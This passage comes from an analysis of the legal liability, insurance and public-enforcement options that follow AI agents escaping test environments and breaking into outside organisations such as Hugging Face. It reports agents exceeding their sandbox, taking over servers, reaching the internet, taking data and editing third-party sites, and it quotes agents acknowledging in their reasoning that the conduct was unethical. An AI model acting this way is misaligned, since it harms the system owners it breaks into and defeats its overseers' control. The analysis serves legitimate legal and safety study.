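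The appeals court's decision concerned only a preliminary injunction, and Smith expressly did not address whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what its assistant did. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

### California's section 502

Section 502 suits an owner better than the federal act in several ways. Subdivision (c)(7) is the most useful to the victim of an escape because it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer. Hugging Face would need to show only that OpenAI knowingly caused the entry to the servers, not that OpenAI itself entered them. LASST's complaint relies on the same words.

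| | Federal act, section 1030(g) | California, section 502(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation | The owner or lessee of the computer, program or data |
| Minimum loss | Usually $5,000 in a year | None |
| Mental state | Intentional access, for most claims | Knowing conduct |
| Causing someone else's access | Not expressly covered | Covered |
| Damages | Compensation, usually for economic loss only | Compensation, and punitive damages for wilful violations involving malice, fraud or oppression |
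| Attorneys' fees | No provision | Court may award them |
| Claims over negligent software design | Excluded | No express exclusion |
| Time limit | Two years | Three years |

An owner's compensatory damages can also include the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or deleted anything, according to the law firm Shouse Law Group. This would help a company whose files an agent only read, since it usually has to pay for such a check even if it has no damaged data to restore.

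Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California* describes a federal appeals court's view that the federal act targets unauthorised access, while California's targets the unauthorised taking or use of information. On that reading, OpenAI could not defend itself under section 502 by arguing that its agents had logged in with working, though leaked, passwords. California's courts disagree about whether the reading is right, but the answer would matter little in the Hugging Face case, because the agents both entered without permission and took data.

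Under section 502, a plaintiff must still prove that someone knowingly accessed the computer or caused the access. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Smith accepted that California's definition of access might be broader than the federal one, but he rejected Amazon's section 502 claim for the same reason as its federal claim.

### Did the developer intend the break-in?

OpenAI intended its agents to hack a mock network. LASST alleges that the company disabled their cyber guardrails and gave them tasks that they could not solve in the intended way, which might have encouraged them to look for an unintended one. But Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that nothing indicates the developers directed their agents to enter anyone else's network. He called it "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies were trying to do this.

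The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. If a user tells an agent to break into a company, the user has the necessary intent and the agent is just the instrument. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent with strong hacking skills, the result may depend on how predictable the break-in was. The hardest case to prove is one in which an agent authorised to look for weaknesses in a defined environment gets out and enters someone else's system, and neither its developer nor its operator anticipated this. OpenAI's account of what happened roughly fits this third case.

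A claimant could use statistics to argue that the developer intended the incidents. Tort law generally treats people as intending a result if they are substantially certain that it will follow. At the rate Anthropic's first search found, a developer planning a million test runs should expect about 20 incidents. The Restatement (Third) of Torts mostly rejects this kind of argument. It would limit the substantial-certainty rule to cases where the defendant knows that a particular victim, or someone in a small group in one place, will be harmed. A construction company knows that some of its workers will get hurt over the years, but it does not intend their injuries. Judges also might not apply tort law's definition of intent to a criminal statute.

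Google's case may come closest to an intended attack, because the fictional target shared a real company's name. If the instructions told Gemini to attack a company of that name, someone in a sense intended to attack the real one. But that person believed the company was fictional, so they would not have known that a real owner had refused permission. The mistake may have been careless, but carelessness is not enough under either statute.

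### Did it know about the escapes and carry on?

LASST's main allegation is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards and failed to restrain them.

According to Just Security, a person acts knowingly under most criminal statutes if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, even if they do not realise it is illegal. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff knew about the forbidden internet access and the server takeover.

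These facts are strong evidence of negligence, but they do not show that anyone knew agents would enter another company's computers. Reaching the internet is different from breaking into someone else's server. If OpenAI's account of the dates is right, it did not knowingly let the intrusion continue.

Wilful blindness could fill this gap, but it is hard to prove. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required a defendant to have believed that a fact was highly probable and to have deliberately avoided learning it. Recklessness was not enough. LASST's best evidence is that OpenAI resumed testing within two days of finding the takeover. OpenAI can cite the repairs it made in between. The repairs may have been inadequate, but a company trying to stay ignorant is unlikely to have made them.

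LASST might also argue that OpenAI knew everything its employees collectively knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, even if no single employee knew all of it. This could defeat OpenAI's argument that its leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. But the warnings of May, June and July, taken together, would still show only that OpenAI knew of a serious risk, unless one of those employees knew that the agents were attacking outsiders. Other courts have also been reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining the knowledge of several employees who were each innocent.

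The argument that a developer acted knowingly will be stronger in the next case. Alston & Bird note that their doubts about proving knowledge assume no earlier incidents involving the same agent or model, and that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the result. A developer that finds its agents inside a stranger's system and lets the test run for another hour would struggle to deny that it knowingly caused the access during that hour. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and who approved each reduction in safeguards. Those records could support a careful developer's defense, but plaintiffs could also use them to prove what a careless developer knew.

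### Does the agents' own knowledge count?

The agents seem to have recognised what they were doing. LASST's complaint cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. The complaint also cites an OpenAI blog post, which reports that another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If 700 employees had taken part in the attack and some had written such things, LASST would have little trouble proving that the company knew.

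Treating software like employees in this respect would require a large change in the law. Corporate criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, and AI does not have intent in the conventional sense, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out. Raj also thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intent to the company. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is a further obstacle, since a tool that is not a person under the statute can hardly have the knowledge the statute requires of a person.

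LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, but OpenAI can deny that it knew about the break-in without blaming its agents.

In civil cases, Section 502 attributes a child's conduct to the parent or guardian who has custody. California's legislature therefore considered computer intruders for whom someone else is responsible and wrote a special rule for them, but it has written no such rule for AI agents. A judge could treat the rule for parents as a useful analogy, but would more likely infer that the legislature must act again before a developer becomes responsible in the same way.

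A presumption about the agent's state of mind, like the one in the Rhode Island bill, would solve much of this problem. Without such a law, a claimant's best argument in California is that the developer's own staff knew enough and caused the access. On the public record, Hugging Face could probably prove more easily that OpenAI was careless.

### The prospects of prosecution

Prosecutors would face the same difficulty and would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. Former prosecutors disagree about how serious this obstacle is. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. If an escaped agent caused substantial damage, he said, the department would have to consider whether to make an example of its developer.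 Raj doubts that the companies had the knowledge or intent that the law mentions in several places. Sid Mody, another former cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the law could develop in several directions.

Raj's reading fits the federal act's text better, because even the offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. Zweiback's reading would be more convincing if investigators found messages showing that someone at a developer knew an agent was attacking outsiders and left it running.

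The government has sent mixed signals about whom it will prosecute. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it creates no new offence. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, has promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told senators that the bureau should focus on people who create rogue models intending to commit crimes. None of the developers that disclosed escapes in 2026 fits that description, and the FBI had announced no investigation of them when Tucker's report appeared on 24 September.

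A conviction could help the victim too, because federal courts can order an offender to pay restitution.

### Trespass to chattels

American courts handled unwanted computer access under an old tort, trespass to chattels, before most victims used the statutes. The tort covers intentional interference with someone else's movable property, such as taking a car for a drive or, more recently, overloading a server. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, several courts applied it to junk email and to automated programs that searched websites.

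California's Supreme Court limited this use by four votes to three in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six mass emails over nearly two years to as many as 35,000 of the company's employees. The majority held that Intel's lost work time and its efforts to block the messages were not injuries to its computers. Intel asked only for an injunction, but the court required actual or threatened injury to the property even to grant one.

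Hugging Face could probably satisfy this requirement because it had to rebuild compromised machines, but an organisation would probably fail to satisfy it if an agent had only read its files.

Trespass also requires intent, though a less demanding kind. A trespasser must intend to use or interfere with the property, but need not know that it belongs to someone else or that they lack permission. If Google directed its model at a system it wrongly believed was part of a test, that mistake might defeat a claim under section 502 but would not necessarily be a defence to trespass. OpenAI did not direct its agents at Hugging Face, so trespass offers Hugging Face little that section 502 does not. Unlike trespass, section 502 also does not require damage to the computers.

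### Britain and Australia

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime but gives victims no right to sue under it. A criminal court can order a convicted offender to pay compensation. Otherwise, a British company would have to sue under the general law, including negligence, breach of confidence and trespass to goods. Individuals can also claim compensation under data protection law.

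Under the British offence, the defendant must intend to gain access to a program or data, but need not have a particular computer in mind. This would suit escapes quite well, because a developer that told its agents to hack could not defend itself merely by saying that it intended a different target. But the prosecution must also prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, so a developer that believed its agents were attacking only a mock network would have a good defence.

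Australia's federal Criminal Code also punishes unauthorised access without giving the victim a civil claim, but it allows more ways to prove a company's state of mind. For offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors can rely on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, even if no senior manager approved the act. This could apply to a developer that had come to treat escapes as a normal part of testing.

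Under Australian federal criminal law, a court could order reparation to Services Australia only after a conviction. Without one, the agency would have to bring an ordinary civil claim. It might do better under the American federal act, which can protect computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications. But it would have to prove that OpenAI intentionally accessed the agency's portal, and OpenAI says it discovered the access only about two months later.

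## Insurance and compensation funds

A company with cyber insurance can claim for a break-in without proving what the developer knew or intended, or even knowing whose agent was responsible. If Hugging Face had a policy, it could have called its insurer the weekend it found the intrusion, about a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Supporters of insurance and compensation funds want more victims to have this option because a lawsuit can take years and still fail.

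*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes tort liability (the stick), immunity in return for safeguards (the carrot), and a no-fault scheme that pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame (the net). No such no-fault scheme exists for AI agents, so for now a victim has to rely on ordinary insurance. After an escape, the victim would claim for its own losses on its first-party insurance, and the developer would claim on its liability insurance for what it must pay to others.

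### The victim's own policy

A typical cyber policy pays for forensic investigation, system recovery, legal costs, ransom payments and income lost while systems are down, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Lost income is usually the largest part of a claim. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists and rebuilt servers. A court might refuse to award these kinds of costs in tort, but cyber insurers routinely pay them.

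The policy must first cover the event, and most policies require a security failure such as unauthorised access. Rosanes (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, argues that insurers did not write standard policies for a breach like Hugging Face's, which no human directed. The gap looks fairly small for the victim, because OpenAI's agents had no permission to be in Hugging Face's systems. The hard cases that Claims Journal describes involve a company's own agent causing damage through access the company gave it.

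An insurer might still dispute a claim if its policy defines an attacker as a "person", since a federal appeals court has called Perplexity's agent a tool, not a person. But courts usually interpret ambiguous policy language against the insurer that wrote it.

Insurers also exclude war and, increasingly, attacks by states. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya malware attack, which Western governments attributed to Russia. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court refused to let its insurers use an old war exclusion to deny the claim. Since March 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. An agent that escapes from a private company's test is not a state-backed attack, but the exclusion could delay payment while nobody knows where the intrusion came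 from. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies.

The policy also limits how much the insurer pays. Suppose a breach costs a company $8 million, and its policy has a $500,000 retention (the part the company pays itself) and a $5 million limit. The insurer pays $5 million and the company bears the other $3 million. An uninsured victim, as the German wiki may well have been, bears the whole loss.

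### Subrogation

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually sue whoever caused the loss. This right, called subrogation, could matter more for escapes than for ordinary hacking, because an insurer can seldom find a criminal hacker, let alone collect from one. OpenAI, by contrast, has money, has identified itself, and has published an account of what its agents did.

The insurer takes over the victim's claim with all its weaknesses, so if *Intel v. Hamidi* or the rule on purely financial loss would defeat Hugging Face's claim, it would defeat the insurer's too. But the insurer may have a better reason to sue. It expects to pay for more break-ins of this kind, so a favourable ruling would be worth more to it than the money at stake in one case. It also doesn't need to stay on good terms with a leading AI company.

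Delangue's statement that Hugging Face would not take legal action for the time being does not prevent an insurer from suing. A signed settlement releasing OpenAI might prevent it, so policies generally forbid policyholders to give up such claims without the insurer's consent. The victim's earlier contracts can also bind the insurer. If a breached company had accepted a developer's terms of service, and those terms covered the break-in, any cap on damages in them would also apply to the insurer.

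The insurer and the victim must divide any money they recover from the developer. Suppose they recover $6 million in the example above. Many states, including California, start from the rule that the victim must be made whole first, so the victim would receive its uninsured $3 million and the insurer the remaining $3 million. A clearly worded policy can reverse this order, so that the insurer recovers its $5 million first and the victim receives $1 million.

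In California, a developer cannot get damages reduced on the ground that the victim had insurance. But without subrogation, which lets insurers recover from the developer what they paid to victims, a developer whose victims were all well insured might never be asked to pay.

### Will the developer's insurer pay?

A victim usually cannot claim directly on the developer's liability policy. The victim must first win a judgment or reach a settlement, and the insurer may then dispute whether the policy applies.

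General liability policies, which most businesses buy, pay for bodily injury and damage to tangible property. The standard American wording doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so these policies would probably not pay for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Technology errors and omissions policies pay for mistakes in products or services that the policyholder supplies to others. They fit these cases badly because a developer testing its own model isn't supplying it to anyone, and products liability fits badly for the same reason. The liability part of a cyber policy is more likely to apply, because it often covers claims that a security failure let the policyholder's systems attack someone else's. OpenAI's agents took over a server in the company's test environment before they got out, which looks like a security failure.

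An insurer could also look at what the developer disclosed when it bought or renewed the policy. If the developer renewed in June without mentioning that its agents had reached the internet in May, the insurer might try to cancel the policy altogether.

Intentional acts are a bigger difficulty. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code forbids an insurer to pay for a loss that the policyholder caused wilfully, but lets it pay for negligence. A victim that needs the insurance money therefore has a reason not to prove that the developer acted wilfully. If it shows that the developer's staff knew their agents were inside a stranger's system and left them running, it may win under the computer misuse statute but give the insurer grounds to refuse payment. This hardly matters when the defendant is OpenAI, which could pay a claim of this size itself, but it could decide whether the victim of a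 small developer gets anything.

Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against a company's leaders. The Financial Times reported in October that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over agents that had escaped their developers' control, and were worried that executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic might be held responsible for their models. A summary on the Chinese news site Sina, *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), adds that insurers and their lawyers had begun studying whether the insurers would have to pay if the incidents led to lawsuits. This cover would mostly help shareholders who sue over a fall in the company's value. A company breached by an agent would benefit only if it could hold an executive personally liable.

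### Exclusions and new policies in 2025 and 2026

Most policies do not mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of March over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such "silent" cover, which insurers had neither priced nor excluded. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

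Silence can help a policyholder, because the insurer has not excluded the loss, but it also invites a dispute. Insurers have seen this before. After NotPetya, many found that property policies which never mentioned cyberattacks might cover them, and Lloyd's made its members state their position either way. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, think AI insurance is going through the same change, with some insurers adding cover and others removing it. The main steps they record include these:

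| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Armilla | Launches AI liability insurance, and raises the limit to $25 million in January 2026 |
| July 2025 | AIUC | Launches publicly, offering up to $50 million of cover tied to a safety audit |
| Late 2025 | W. R. Berkley | Files a broad AI exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies |
| January 2026 | Verisk, which drafts standard US policy wording | Its optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies take effect |
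| January 2026 | Testudo | Starts selling AI liability insurance with backing from Lloyd's |
| March 2026 | HSB, part of Munich Re | Launches AI liability insurance for small businesses |

Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* names AIG and Great American among the other insurers that have asked regulators to approve exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have so far approved more than 80 per cent of such exclusion forms.

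Verisk's exclusions may matter less to the victims of 2026 than they seem, because general liability policies probably would not have covered a pure data breach. They would matter if an escaped agent shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died. Berkley's exclusion is a greater threat to victims because it applies to policies that do cover financial loss.

Cyber insurers have been slower to exclude AI. Greg Eskins of the insurance broker Marsh told Reuters (republished by Claims Journal) that underwriters see the importance of continuing to cover such events. QBE's head of cyber called AI a "risk amplifier" rather than a fundamentally new risk. But some insurers are discussing exclusions for failures that hit many organisations at once, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* mentions moves to cap AI losses in cyber policies.

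The new AI policies mainly suit businesses that use models, and cover problems such as invented answers and copyright infringement. A $50 million limit might well be enough for a breach like Hugging Face's, though the company has not published its losses. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies deploying AI need limits 10 to 100 times higher. They also advise insurers to exclude, at least for now, losses from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. This makes sense for insurers, but it would leave a gap in coverage when a frontier developer causes the harm.

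### What lawmakers could require

Most proposals for closing that gap would make developers pay in advance, or promise to pay, for harm to outsiders.

| | Compulsory liability insurance | Pool on the nuclear model | No-fault fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | Each developer, through premiums | Each developer, through premiums and a further charge if any member has a large accident | Usually the industry, through a levy |
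| What triggers payment | A judgment or settlement against the developer | Liability for an accident, with some defences waived if it is serious enough | Proof that an agent caused a loss the fund covers |
| Can the victim still sue? | Yes, and it may have to | Yes, but the law caps the total payout | Not in a scheme that replaces liability, though some funds let claimants refuse an award and sue |

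Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, compare compulsory insurance for AI developers to the insurance drivers must carry. It would guarantee victims a minimum level of protection even if a developer could not pay what it owed. They suggest that large developers might instead prove they have enough money of their own.

Liability insurance pays only what the developer legally owes. If California's courts decide that Hugging Face cannot recover its investigation costs, a compulsory policy will not cover them. That is one reason Weil and colleagues combine compulsory insurance with strict liability for some AI harms. They also want larger punitive damages, which the developer would have to pay itself because California does not allow liability insurers to cover them.

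A statute requiring insurance would also have to deal with exclusions. Otherwise, a developer could comply by buying a policy that excluded AI or hacking tests. Britain's compulsory motor insurance offers one solution. The insurer must usually pay an injured third party even where it could have refused to pay the driver, and it can then try to recover the money from the driver.

One model for a compensation pool is the Price-Anderson Act, which covers accidents at large nuclear plants. Congress passed it in 1957 and has extended it to 2065. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, these two layers of cover total a little over $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, but the act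 commits Congress to reviewing the accident and deciding what further compensation is necessary.

Victims can still sue in federal court, and the insurance covers anyone who might be liable, including contractors. An AI version could therefore spare victims a dispute between a developer and a firm like Irregular over who was at fault.

The aftermath of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident supports the claim that insurance is faster than litigation. Insurers opened a local office within days and paid living expenses to families who had left the area, without requiring proof that anyone had been careless. Residents who blamed radiation for their illnesses had to sue, and they lost after more than 20 years of litigation.

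Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers might form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, based partly on the nuclear industry's system of self-regulation. Each member would have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and its ratings affect the operators' insurance premiums.

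The total available under Price-Anderson, the nuclear scheme, is harder to copy, because five AI developers would each have to promise more than $3 billion to match it. Their accidents are also unusually likely to share a cause, since Irregular was involved in tests by Anthropic, Meta and Google. Price-Anderson covers injury, property damage and loss of use of property, so a pool with the same definition would collect a great deal of money but might pay Hugging Face very little.

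**A no-fault fund.** In the safety net that Haykel describes, compensation does not depend on liability. A legislature would have to define the event that triggers payment, and escapes are easier to define than most AI harms. The fund could pay whenever an agent that its developer is testing enters a computer without the owner's permission. Hugging Face could then claim its costs from the fund without arguing about what OpenAI should have noticed in May.

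Existing funds differ on whether claimants can still sue. New Zealand's accident scheme bars most suits for personal injury. The American programme for people injured by vaccines allows a claimant to refuse the award and sue the manufacturer, although not over the vaccine's design. That programme is financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

A fund can pay only victims who know about the break-in. Services Australia did not know for 84 days, and neither a fund nor a lawsuit could have helped it during that time. The fund's rules could require developers to report every escape, which American law does not clearly require now.

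A flat levy has an obvious weakness, which is that it charges careful and careless developers the same. A no-fault fund would also uncover less about what went wrong, because nobody would have to prove fault. Haykel calls for more work on combining the stick, the carrot and the net. In one combination, the fund would pay the victim at once and then take over the victim's claim against the developer, as an insurer does through subrogation. For a victim like Hugging Face, this looks better than a fund or a lawsuit alone, provided the law also gave the fund a claim it could win.

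### Setting a price with little loss data

Insurers normally set premiums from past losses, and there are hardly any from escaped agents. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI barely appeared.

Anthropic's first search of its records gives some idea of frequency. At the rate it found, a million test runs would produce about 20 incidents. The expected cost would be $1 million if the average victim lost $50,000, or $100 million if the average loss was $5 million. Because so few victims have published their losses, an insurer would struggle to tell which figure was closer. Better containment since July may also have changed the frequency.

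Trout and colleagues accept that AI changes too fast for loss tables ever to be up to date. They propose that insurers base premiums on tests of the system itself, much as cyber insurers hire people to try to break into a client's network. But a June report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose", as quoted in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*.

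Poor data makes insurance expensive and coverage limits low, but does not have to prevent it. In 1957 insurers had almost no experience of reactor accidents. They pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover, and the US government promised another $500 million. A no-fault fund needs even less data, because it can raise its levy after a year of high payouts.

### Many losses at once

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent of one another. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that an executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. According to a count cited by Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments. Leung and colleagues found no product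 that publicly offered to cover losses across many customers from one AI provider's error.

The objection is strongest for a flaw in a released model that thousands of businesses use. The escapes of 2026 each harmed a handful of organisations, and an insurer could treat them much like ordinary hacking. But the damage from an escaped agent can spread. The code that an Anthropic agent posted to a public software registry ran on 15 machines in about an hour, and a more popular package could have reached many more.

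For a disaster on that scale, Trout and colleagues think private insurers could manage losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. They would look to governments to cover anything much larger. Taxpayers would then carry part of a risk that developers had created. Critics have long objected to Price-Anderson's liability cap for the same reason.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

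Rune Kvist, a founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often require customers to take specific steps. One precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment that was causing fires. Its standards later became part of building codes.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison and a less encouraging one. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied insurers' filings with state regulators and found that some insurers had based their prices partly on competitors' prices, and that many used fairly crude measures such as a customer's revenue. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to require basic protections such as a second step at login. Those protections were already well understood,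 but there is not yet an agreed list of measures that contain a frontier agent.

Insurance can also make it harder to learn from an accident. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with dozens of people who handle breaches and finds that insurers commonly send a breached customer to a lawyer first. The lawyer hires the forensic investigators and often tells them not to write a report, in case a court later orders the company to hand it over. Trout and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want insurers to demand a structured account of what happened before settling a major claim.

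Insurance could make it harder for victims to prove negligence. A negligence claim by Hugging Face would rely heavily on OpenAI's technical report, which an insurer's lawyers might have advised OpenAI not to publish. A law that required developers to carry insurance would therefore also need to require them to disclose when their agents escape.

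## Public enforcement, and proposals to limit private suits

Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI for now, and the Philadelphia police lost nothing that a court could easily value. A public authority could act in both cases, because it does not need to have suffered a loss itself. It can also demand documents before filing a case, which a private claimant generally cannot do. Some laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, rely almost entirely on public enforcement. They let the state attorney general seek penalties from a frontier developer, but give victims no right to sue for a violation.

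Other proposals would protect developers who meet safety duties from some private suits. Governments can enforce the law without granting that protection. California, for example, has sued OpenAI without limiting anyone else's right to sue.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). LASST's suit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, but the attorney general can seek civil penalties and does not have to show that the state lost money.

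California alleges that about 1,200 agents used the message board in July and that roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 actions. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) notes that the count of actions matches Hugging Face's reconstruction of its logs.

Much of the complaint is about other incidents. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing ("at least 80" in Bonta's press release). Some of these incidents may not have harmed outsiders. In one, the agents got administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. But the state names several outside victims. It alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to the software registry RubyGems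 in May and June, and made about 17,000 edits to DseWiki, the German wiki. RubyGems stopped accepting new registrations from 12 to 16 May and removed more than 500 packages. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state alleges that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

The claim that OpenAI misled people is based on the company's assurances about safety. California alleges that OpenAI did not run the continuous monitoring called for in its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In the complaint, California also cites the warnings of May to July as evidence that the attack was foreseeable.

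California Attorney General Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, it weakens one of the main arguments for public enforcement, that the state can find out what a private victim cannot. The state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time.

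OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would keep engaging with Bonta's office. Pusateri has a point about fairness, because Anthropic, Google and Meta are Californian companies whose agents also broke into other organisations, and the state has not announced a suit against any of them. But his argument is a weak legal defence, because industry custom does not excuse carelessness. It is also unclear whether the other companies lost control of their agents as often, since nobody has published figures for them using the same definition.

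### Public nuisance

Public nuisance began in medieval England as an offence against the king, such as blocking a highway. Authorities later used it against river pollution and foul-smelling workshops. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, as something that harms health or obstructs the free use of property so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a community or a "considerable number of persons" at the same time. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang in San Jose, California's Supreme Court added that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable.

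States have since tried to apply the doctrine to whole industries, with mixed results. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted it for that use while knowing the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law does not extend to making, marketing and selling lawful products.

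OpenAI's tests look more like the older cases. The company ran the agents itself and did not sell them, so it is closer to a factory whose smoke drifts over the town than to a manufacturer whose customers misuse a product. The state will have more trouble showing that the agents interfered with the public, and not just with a series of private companies. RubyGems may be its best example, because nobody could open a new account there for several days. Bonta argues more broadly that the tests endanger any computer connected to the internet. A judge might accept that, but it would stretch a doctrine that courts have mostly applied to health, land and public places.

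OpenAI can also argue that the nuisance ended when the agents left Hugging Face in July, so there is nothing left for a court to order it to abate, or remove. The 80 incidents weaken that argument because they suggest a continuing practice rather than a single episode. Headwaters Wire also reports an allegation that helps the state, which is that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and the pause ended on 1 October.

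### What a harmed business would receive

Bonta wants an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, disgorgement (giving up money made from unlawful conduct) and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The penalty total depends mostly on what the judge counts as a violation. In an earlier case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted individual deceptive communications, and California won about $302 million. The table applies three ways of counting violations to OpenAI. The figure of one million people in the last row is hypothetical.

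| One violation is | Number | Maximum for each defendant |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| An action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $44 million |
| A person misled about the tests | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

Hugging Face would receive none of the penalties, because the state and the county share them. Disgorged money would probably not reach it either. Under a 2023 California law, such money generally goes into a fund for victims of consumer fraud, and a hacked company does not obviously qualify. It is also hard to say what OpenAI earned from the test, since the test involved no sales.

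The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order restitution, but only of money or property that the defendant obtained through the unlawful practice. OpenAI's agents took data from Hugging Face, not the money it spent on forensic specialists and new servers, so restitution would not cover those costs. An abatement order would not cover them either, since the court in *ConAgra* explained that abatement removes a future hazard and does not compensate anyone for past harm.

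A victory for the state could still help a victim indirectly. An injunction might prevent another break-in, and the trial would make more evidence public. If the judge found that OpenAI had tested its agents without adequate monitoring, California's courts might not let the company contest that finding again when Hugging Face sued. A settlement would be much less useful, because companies that settle with a state usually admit nothing. The time limits on Hugging Face's own claims would keep running during the state's case.

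Hugging Face could also bring a public nuisance claim itself. California allows private claims if the nuisance is "specially injurious" to the claimant, which courts generally take to mean an injury different in kind from everyone else's. Having agents inside its servers is plainly different from facing a general risk of attack. Unlike the attorney general, Hugging Face could ask for damages.

### Florida, the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission

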